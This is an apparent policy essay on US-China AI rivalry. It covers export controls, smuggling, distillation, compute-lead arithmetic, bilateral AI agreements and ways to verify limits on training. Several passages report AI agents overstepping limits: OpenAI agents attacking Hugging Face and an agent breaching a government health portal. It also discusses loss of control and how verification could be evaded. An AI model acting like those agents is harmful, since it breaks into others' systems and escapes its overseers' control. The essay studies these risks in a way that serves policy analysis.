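The computing power Chinese labs can use is a better guide than Huawei's output to what they can train. ChinaTalk estimates that China can use about an eighth of the world's total. America has part of the other seven-eighths, so its advantage by this measure must be less than seven to one.

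### Where the controls leak

Smuggled chips may add a lot to China's supply, but estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about as much as the American company xAI had. Its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the high end, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

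The House Select Committee on the CCP also found gaps in the controls on chipmaking. Chinese factories could keep restricted machines running after buying them, and Chinese firms used shell companies to get past manufacturers' customer checks. McGuire says TSMC made nearly three million processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls.

Chinese companies could legally get round the controls by renting chips abroad until the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. The rule restricts large rentals to Chinese companies and requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies there are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote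 Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already renting too much to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, and that the rule also covers data centres that train models for such customers. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, and Washington may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

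The rule might not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, used to say its regulations did not cover renting out computing power and had asked Congress to expand its authority. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The bureau is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so it could also change the details.

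Distillation gives Chinese labs much of the benefit of American computing power without the chips. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as part of a campaign to make up for China's shortage of computing power. A former ByteDance researcher cited by Anthropic said Chinese labs use distillation to avoid building their own systems for producing training data.

A lab can only distill a model it has access to. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Restrictions like this protect a lead but reduce foreign sales, which conflicts with the government's aim of having the world use American AI.

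### The decision to sell H200 chips

Washington has also chosen to let China buy some advanced chips. On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which has over six times the processing power of the best Nvidia chip that China could previously buy. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing export licences for such chips by default and began to judge each application on its merits, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

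The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, argued that how many chips Washington allows matters far more than which chip model it allows. In March, IFP (2026) estimated that the new policy could allow up to a million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make that year. Washington has reportedly limited each customer to 75,000 chips.

A licence does not guarantee a sale. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang said in 2026 that the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen to zero (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, 2026). Some commentators in China want the country to buy the best chips available so that it does not fall further behind, while others would rather it relied on Chinese ones (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Acceleration or Autonomy?*).

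### Whether controls help China become self-reliant

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Sales figures support this. Nvidia claimed 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. In 2025 its share was 55% and Chinese companies had 41%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

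Huawei's customers also help it improve. Its software is years behind Nvidia's, partly because demanding AI companies have found the faults in Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could now do the same for Huawei, though they still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia's.

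Chinese companies gained share in their home market while Nvidia was unable to sell its best chips there, but they still cannot make enough chips to meet demand. Their larger share therefore does not mean that China has more computing power. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that SMIC would have bought an EUV machine in 2019 if the sale had gone ahead, and could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. That is speculative, but it is hard to see how losing access to the best machines would have helped SMIC.

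The critics' argument therefore applies more to the ban on chip sales than to the controls on machines and memory. The sales ban gives Huawei customers, while the other controls limit how many chips it can make. As long as Huawei cannot meet demand, American chips would mostly add to China's total supply, as IFP argues. Once Huawei can meet demand, American chips would take business from it, and selling them might slow China's industry.

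That point still looks some years away. Epoch AI calculates that even if China expanded its memory production very quickly, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028. But forecasts about chips can quickly become outdated. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reported in 2025 that the best Western chip was three times as powerful as the best Chinese one, down from about ten times in 2018. Later that year, McGuire put the gap at five times and expected it to reach 17 times by 2027, based on Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans.

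### How many months a compute advantage buys

America leads China in AI by only a few months, which is surprisingly little given its large advantage in computing power. The lead is short partly because AI advances so fast that a follower soon has the computing power the leader had before.

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire. Scher and colleagues' figures suggest that better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year, which has the same effect as tripling computing power. Together, they multiply effective computing power by about 12.6 a year (4.2 × 3). If both countries keep up that pace and use the same algorithms, a country with 12.6 times as much computing power as its rival is one year ahead. The lead in years is log(advantage) ÷ log(12.6), where the advantage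 is the ratio of the two countries' computing power.

| Advantage in computing power | Lead it would give |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 4 times | 7 months |
| 11 times | 11 months |
| 16 times | 13 months |
| 49 times | 18 months |
| 160 times | 24 months |

Each doubling of the advantage adds only about three months to the lead. A 16-fold advantage gives a lead that matches ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead before distillation cuts it roughly in half.

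The 11-fold advantage that Anthropic cites would give American labs a lead of about 11 months, slightly less than the 12 to 24 months it hopes for, and only if distillation stopped. Anthropic can reply that American labs would not share their algorithms, and that more computing power helps them find better ones. Both factors would lengthen the lead, but a two-year lead would depend heavily on them.

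The same calculation shows how much chip sales could shorten the lead. IFP estimates that unlimited H200 sales to China could cut the American advantage in new computing power from at least 21-fold to between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold. If labs relied only on that year's chips, a lead of 14 months or more would shrink to between one and nine months.

### From a better model to a decisive strategic advantage

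A country that has the best model for a few months is still a long way from dominating its rivals. For that to happen, five things would have to be true:

1. Its developers reach a new level of ability first.
2. AI systems then speed up AI research so much that a small lead in ability becomes a large one.
3. The country turns its AI into military power before its rivals catch up.
4. That power overcomes its rivals' defences, including their nuclear weapons.
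5. Its government can control the AI and is willing to use it in this way.

American labs have usually met the first condition. The second is the main reason to think that a lead of months could matter enormously. Suppose American AI systems become good enough to triple the speed of research, and Chinese systems reach the same point six months later. In those six months, America makes 18 months' worth of progress at the old speed. China's research then triples in speed too, so China can make the same progress in six months. It remains six months behind, but the gap in ability is three times as large as before.

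The lead in months grows only if China's research speeds up less than America's. A chip shortage could cause that, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its computing power for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment. If Chinese research only doubled in speed, China would reach the level America had reached 12 months after its own speed-up a full year later than America did. Distillation would narrow the gap again unless American labs kept their best models to themselves.

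Amodei's evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development supports the second condition, but it does not show how much faster development will get. Experiments take time, and some problems may get harder as researchers solve the easier ones. A brief speed-up of two or three times would probably make the lead more valuable without leading to world domination.

The third condition is easiest to meet in cyberspace, because an attacker can use new software almost at once. An advantage can appear quickly in defence too. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, with access to its Mythos model, fixed more security flaws in April 2026 than in all of 2025. A country with a lasting six-month lead would get the first chance to find flaws with each new model, but it would have to act quickly because its rival would soon have a similar tool.

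Ships, missiles and drones take longer. An AI system could design a better drone in an afternoon, but factories would still have to build thousands and soldiers would have to learn to use them. A six-month lead is short for military procurement, so AI would have to speed up manufacturing as well as research.

Fearon's doubts about a flawless first strike apply to the fourth condition, and Katzke and Futerman's warning about loss of control applies to the fifth.

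A decisive advantage requires all five conditions to hold, so small disagreements about each one produce large disagreements about the chance of such an advantage. Someone who gives each of the last four a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of a decisive advantage at about 6%, while someone who gives each 90% should put it at 66%. Even 6% would be a serious risk, but policies that make war or a loss of control more likely carry serious risks too.

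### Whether adoption matters more

Many people who doubt that any country will gain a decisive advantage think the country that uses AI most widely will win. For example, if a model makes its users 10% more productive and half of all workers use it, output rises by 5%. A better model that makes its users 15% more productive but reaches only a quarter of workers raises output by less than 4%.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that America would have the decisive advantage if everything depended on computing power and the race to AGI. But in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, he argues that China puts more weight on efficiency, adoption and AI for robots and other machines. Beijing's "AI+" initiative promotes AI throughout the economy.

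In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares Anthropic's certainty about the rivalry to religious dogma. In his research on earlier industrial revolutions, he found that countries gained most by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, even when other countries had led in inventing them. If AI follows that pattern, training ordinary engineers to use it may help a country more than having a slightly better model.

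Computing power still matters on this view, because serving hundreds of millions of users takes many chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that America's larger stock of chips would still help it transform its economy. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. China may therefore struggle to adopt AI as widely as its government wants.

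A lead of a few months for American labs does not give the American armed forces a matching lead, because they still have to buy the models, connect them to their weapons and change how units fight. An army with an older model that its officers trust and practise with may do better than one that has just received the best model.

Adoption also depends on public consent. An American town that blocks a data centre reduces the computing power available to serve customers and train new models. If adoption matters most, such opposition could hurt America more than a Chinese lab catching up by a month or two.

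## What China wants and what the two governments have agreed

China will certainly keep developing AI, but it is much less clear whether it would rush towards superintelligence even if America held back. The case for staying ahead assumes that China will race whatever others do.

### What China is racing for

Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026, in testimony that Brookings published, that Chinese policymakers put adoption first and are not aiming for AGI. The "AI+" plan, which China's State Council issued in August 2025, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The latest five-year plan prioritizes robots, and the company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A country could pursue these goals with models several months behind the best.

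Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. China's armed forces want AI for attack as well as defence. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's army hopes to make decisions faster than its enemies. The army would probably welcome better models for this, though it does not necessarily want superintelligence.

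Chan attributes the emphasis on adoption partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. If the shortage is the main reason, China might race to build superintelligence once it had enough chips. But Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington now lets them buy. Bessent told CNBC in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" while China built up its own chip industry, The Straits Times reported. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would want every chip it could get. Beijing seems to be preparing for a longer contest, though it may also fear that Washington will cut off the supply again.

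The evidence therefore supports Bessent's claim that China won't stop developing AI, but not the stronger claim that it would rush to build superintelligence regardless. Nobody knows how Beijing would respond to an offer of equal limits, because Washington has not publicly made one. If Chinese leaders care more about using AI than about reaching superintelligence first, they have less to gain by breaking such a deal, and the two countries are more likely to be in a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma.

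### China's binding AI rules

People who argue that safety rules would put America second often imply that Chinese companies face nothing comparable. In fact China has had binding national rules on AI since 2022, while the United States still has no federal law on frontier models. The main Chinese measures are:

- March 2022: companies must register influential recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.
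- January 2023: companies that offer tools for making deepfakes must label the results and check users' identities.
- August 2023: a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion.
- September 2025: companies must label AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video.
- January 2026: an amended Cybersecurity Law mentions AI for the first time.

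The 2023 rules affect chatbot developers most. A national standard sets out how they should prepare for the assessment. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and breaches of privacy. Most concern a model's output, and very few involve actions it might take by itself.

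Chinese companies face restrictions that are in one respect tougher than those American companies face, because a regulator can keep a chatbot off the market. But the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. They would not have applied to an internal exercise like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and they don't stop a company from using AI to build a more capable successor. Amodei's proposals cover both cases. The rules also do little about people abroad who download a Chinese model and remove its safeguards.

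Beijing treats domestic regulation and international competition as separate matters and is still unwilling to accept outside limits on AI development, according to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report that draws on Bloomberg. But its domestic rules would make such limits easier to carry out if Beijing ever agreed to them. China already has a register of AI services, a testing system and officials who can block a release, while Washington would have to pass a law before it could carry out such limits.

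### Safety at Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers publish little about dangerous capabilities. By one count, only three of 13 leading laboratories had published any safety evaluations. Others may test in private, and some certainly test for the government's assessment, but outsiders can learn little from unpublished results.

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with malicious requests far more often than American models did. The gap matters less than it seems for open-weight models, because users can train away the refusals. Resisting malicious users is also a different problem from keeping an AI agent under control. Despite American models' better refusals, agents built on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, as VOA reported. Chan says Chinese laboratories are now working on coding and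 long autonomous tasks, so they may soon have similar accidents with weaker safeguards.

Some Chinese institutions take severe risks from AI seriously. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, published a non-binding framework for managing such risks, including loss of control. A government-backed framework, also non-binding, followed in September and discussed loss of control too.

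Chan gives a practical reason for the two countries to cooperate, which is that an attacker could split a job between American and Chinese models so that no single company saw enough to become suspicious. American companies could not detect such an attack alone, however far ahead they were. Chan suggests common safety protocols and perhaps a way to share information about suspicious use.

### What Beijing proposes

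China set out its official position in the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it published in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan calls for wider access to computing power, cooperation on open-source models and help for developing countries, with a leading role for the United Nations. Beijing considers a country's lack of access to AI as serious a governance problem as AI that nobody can control. On safety, the plan asks countries to test AI systems, assess risks and share information about threats, but it does not propose any limit on how capable models may become or how fast companies may improve them.

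China has also founded an institution to promote these ideas, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It opened in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members and soon had 37, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. America leads a rival group, Pax Silica, whose 26 signatories want AI supply chains that depend less on China. Kazakhstan belongs to both, so the two groups are not yet closed blocs.

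The United States rejects the global part of China's programme. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in September that America was committed to dialogue but that talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry wants the UN at the centre, but it called talks with Washington an "important pathway" (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). So bilateral talks are the one form of cooperation both governments accept.

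### How Beijing answered the calls to slow down

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for pacing, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about his essay. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should "jointly promote the open and inclusive development of AI" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

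The words that Xinhua quotes never mention the speed of development, though many people took them as a refusal to slow down and Guo clearly did not welcome the idea. In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, which seems to have caused much of the anger. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry had separately accused America of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", after American security agencies complained about distillation.

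Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, expressed the Chinese objection by asking what cooperation would look like if America wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier computing power. Amodei argues that a large lead allows America to be careful and gives China a reason to negotiate. Beijing has little reason to like that argument, because China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage in return for American caution. Beijing's reaction is good evidence that it would refuse Amodei's whole package, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to a pause on equal terms.

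Chinese officials worry about AI. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. According to Vesti.bg, he fears for critical infrastructure, political security and ideological stability. An American negotiator could share his concern about infrastructure while strongly disagreeing with him about ideology.

Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to Chen's ministry. He favours a minimum framework that could survive competition between the two countries, which puts him close to those Americans who want safety rules to hold while the rivalry lasts. A warning system for accidents would fit such a framework, because governments want to hear about dangerous accidents even from an enemy.

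### What the two governments have agreed

The record since 2024 is short, and the governments have published much less about some agreements than about others.

| Date and place | Result | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | An exchange of views on AI risks, with no agreement | Each government gave its own account |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in writing |
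| May 2026, Beijing | A plan for a dialogue between governments on AI | Officials on both sides |
| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans should take part in major military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in a television interview |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump, in remarks to reporters |

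None of these limits AI development. The two sides have not agreed on a cap on training, a level of ability that would trigger extra precautions, or a common test that a model must pass.

Chhabra, who now works at Anthropic and argues that the Communist Party has no interest in coexistence, helped lead the Biden administration's delegation in Geneva. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to give because neither country was known to want machines to make those decisions, but it was still useful because each government had put it in writing.

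The two governments explain the talks of 2026 differently. Bessent credits the talks to America's lead in AI, and in May he said that America would take its own AI practices and values and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for September's talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reported. Each explanation flatters the side that gave it, and each side may also want to know what the other is doing.

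### The dialogue and the incident channel

The September texts from the White House and China's State Council, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, and the State Council expected it "in" November.

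The two governments differ over the dialogue's name. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both sides had agreed to use that term. China's text calls it an AI Dialogue, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference has no practical effect, but it is a reason for caution when only American officials describe what Xi has accepted.

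Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, also lead the AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry says they held the first session during trade talks between 20 and 23 September and agreed to hold the next before the end of November (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Their seniority gives the dialogue access to both presidents. But trade officials are not experts on AI safety, and the arrangement makes it easy for either side to use the AI talks as a bargaining chip. The current trade truce expires in January 2027. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because America had sold weapons to Taiwan, so it might suspend the AI talks too if relations worsened.

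Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Before the September summit, American officials proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, Stan reported. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists or other groups. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one trigger might be an agent that broke into websites in either country. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face, an American company, would have met Triolo's standard but perhaps not Chan's, because it did little damage.

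A government also has to find out about an incident before it can warn anyone. Triolo says both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and no federal law covers the rest of the country. Since November 2025, China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but an AI system can misbehave without causing one. Even the company may not know at first. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but the company did not discover that they were probably responsible until 20 July, so a hotline would have gone unused for that week.

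The channel might be most useful when an attack looks deliberate. If a runaway American agent disabled a Chinese power grid, Chinese leaders might think the American government had ordered it. A quick and honest explanation could prevent retaliation if they believed it. Triolo thinks the channel could survive a crisis if the two sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest but valuable step towards common safety tests, because few Chinese laboratories publish their results. But exchanging methods does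 not oblige anyone to use them, and Bessent did not propose withholding models that fail the tests.

### Human control of military AI

The Shenzhen understanding covers more decisions than the 2024 nuclear statement, but its terms are much less certain. In the same interview, Bessent said first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target during a battle, but the second might not if a general had already approved the operation.

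No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA. In the Chinese account, reported by Global Times, the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it is consistent with his public position, but without a text, either government could later say it had promised something narrower.

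Armies also have a strong reason to interpret the promise loosely, because waiting for human approval may lose them a battle. A commander could keep a human "involved" by giving an officer two seconds to approve each decision, but the officer would learn to approve every one. Liao says commanders under pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations unless the rules clearly define which decisions belong to humans. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

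### Guardrails and the Miami summit

Trump's "joint guardrails" are vaguer still. On 20 November he told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore create some guardrails together, KJZZ reported. The day before, he had told leaders in Shenzhen that America opposed "globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he objects to rules from international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents. Kratsios drew roughly the same distinction. Still, Trump had spent much of the autumn rejecting limits on AI, so his willingness to discuss any with Xi is a real change.

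In its account of Shenzhen, China also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for overall relations, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, had said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most that current relations would allow. An agreement on what counts as an incident would be a fair test of his view, because both governments would have to commit to details but neither would have to slow down.

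Trump and Xi have another chance to make progress on AI at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi plans to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress there would probably have to come from a private meeting between the two presidents.

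## Whether limits on AI development could be verified

If Washington and Beijing agreed to cap the size of training runs, each would want proof that the other was keeping its word. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions:

1. Do companies report truthfully what they use their chips for?
2. Do the models and training runs they report obey the rules?
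3. Do the known data centres also do work that nobody reports?
4. Do any hidden data centres exist?

A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of these was hardest to check, so verification is only about as good as its weakest part.

Most proposals focus on chips because they are easier to track than anything else AI developers need. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips for months, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick and electricity has many other uses.

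### Chip registries and supply-chain records

A registry would give each advanced chip an identity number and track it from the factory until it was scrapped. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a version in which governments would tell an international organisation where their AI chips were and also report the machines that make chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that a registry could record nearly all new AI chips, because TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. But SMIC makes Huawei's chips in China, so the registry would also need inspectors in factories there.

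Finding chips sold before the registry began would be harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. China's smuggled chips would be a particular problem, because Beijing would have to start by declaring chips it was never supposed to have.

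No such registry exists yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 methods by how close they are to use, Ansari (2026) says that building one would take engineering work but no new science.

Chips could also help verify their own location. A server would send a chip a coded question, and the chip would sign its answer with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay would show the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location. For this reason, MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think chips would probably need better protection against tampering.

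### Detection of large data centres

Governments can already use their satellites to look for data centres without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks unusual for a building of its size. When the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images, it found every one above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

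Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100s, though they admit that this figure rests on Clymer's work alone. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Electricity records are similarly limited, because there are many more small data centres to check. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts.

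These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but nobody outside the agencies knows. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites.

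### On-site inspection

As soon as governments let them in, inspectors could count chips, check their identity numbers and install cameras so that nobody could move the chips unnoticed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to a precedent in the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on nuclear material.

Counting the chips in a data centre doesn't show what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips as a partial remedy. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry written answers to customers, but not the huge amounts of data that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing the company's code.

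The MIRI treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues goes further and would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not check. America would lose the most from this rule because it has the most chips.

### Hardware that reports its workload

Software can already guess whether a data centre is training AI from its power use and network traffic. Ansari cites tests in which such software was right 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to fool it.

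Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from a research group at Oxford University, propose a more reliable method:

1. Hardware in each data centre produces a short code, like a fingerprint, for the data and programs its chips use. The code does not reveal the data, but anyone who later sees the data can confirm that it matches.
2. The two governments build and guard a neutral data centre together.
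3. The government under inspection sends its data there in encrypted form. Computers compare the data with the fingerprints and run tests to see whether the work obeyed the rules.
4. Only the result comes out, so neither government sees the other's data.

Some AI chips already have security features that could produce the fingerprints, and the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Ansari says current versions do not work across many chips at once, which a frontier training run would require. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so Beijing could also suspect Nvidia of hiding something in its chips, and Washington could suspect the same of Huawei.

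Separate devices attached to network cables could avoid this problem. They can use older, simpler chips that the two countries could make together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world, but does not address how to find undeclared chips.

Estimates of how long each method would take to develop vary widely:

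| Method | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Could start at once | Scher and Thiergart |
| Devices outside the chips, such as on network cables | Perhaps only several months | Harack and colleagues |
| A secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, then time to install | Scher and Thiergart |
| Meters built into new chips | 18 months to four years, then four more years to become widespread | Ansari, citing earlier work |
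| A full system for checking what data centres compute | A few years | Harack and colleagues |

The sources are not fully independent, because Scher and Miles Brundage both contributed to the Oxford report and Brundage also worked with Baker. The estimates assume that governments or companies make a serious effort. If work on built-in meters began in early 2027, chips with them would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Amodei fears a catastrophic swarm of AI agents within a year, too soon for those chips to help, so an agreement to prevent one would have to rely on inspectors, satellites and people willing to share what they know.

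### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues want six layers of verification, each able to catch cheating on its own. Three use technology: security features in chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and spying.

The methods that rely on people need little preparation and can help with all four questions. How well they would work depends on how many people a cheating government had to involve and how loyal those people were. A government that gets its evidence from a spy may also be unable to show it to other countries without exposing the spy.

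These methods would probably reveal more about America than about China, where a whistleblower would face greater danger and could not turn to a free press. They may also become weaker in both countries as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer employees and fewer people will be able to report it.

### When inspections give away secrets

Even rivals who would both prefer a treaty may be unable to agree on inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors have to see enough to be sure a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. If they need to see more than the state can safely show, no treaty is possible.

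How hard it is to verify limits on data centres depends on what the treaty restricts. Counting chips reveals little beyond the size and location of each site. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. China might still hesitate, because a list of its chips would help Washington enforce export controls and a list of its data centres would help anyone planning to sabotage them.

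Checking what the chips compute could reveal far more. An inspector with access to a training run might be able to steal the model, and America has more to lose from theft because its models are better. The same data centre might serve an army or an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, but that would not help if the army and ordinary customers used the same chips.

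The neutral data centre is meant to avoid this trade-off by having computers check material that human inspectors are not allowed to see. If it worked, inspections could be thorough while revealing little. But one undiscovered software flaw could expose a country's best model to its rival, and systems like Claude Mythos are making such flaws easier to find. Harack and colleagues accept that no such system would be perfect and want more research on whether it could withstand highly sophisticated attacks.

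### Missiles and germs

Washington and Moscow tried arms control both with and without inspections during the Cold War. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could count. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The START I treaty of 1991 therefore let inspectors count a missile's warheads under covers that hid their design. Scher and colleagues point out that the two countries also shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off was manageable here because inspectors could learn the number of warheads without learning how they worked.

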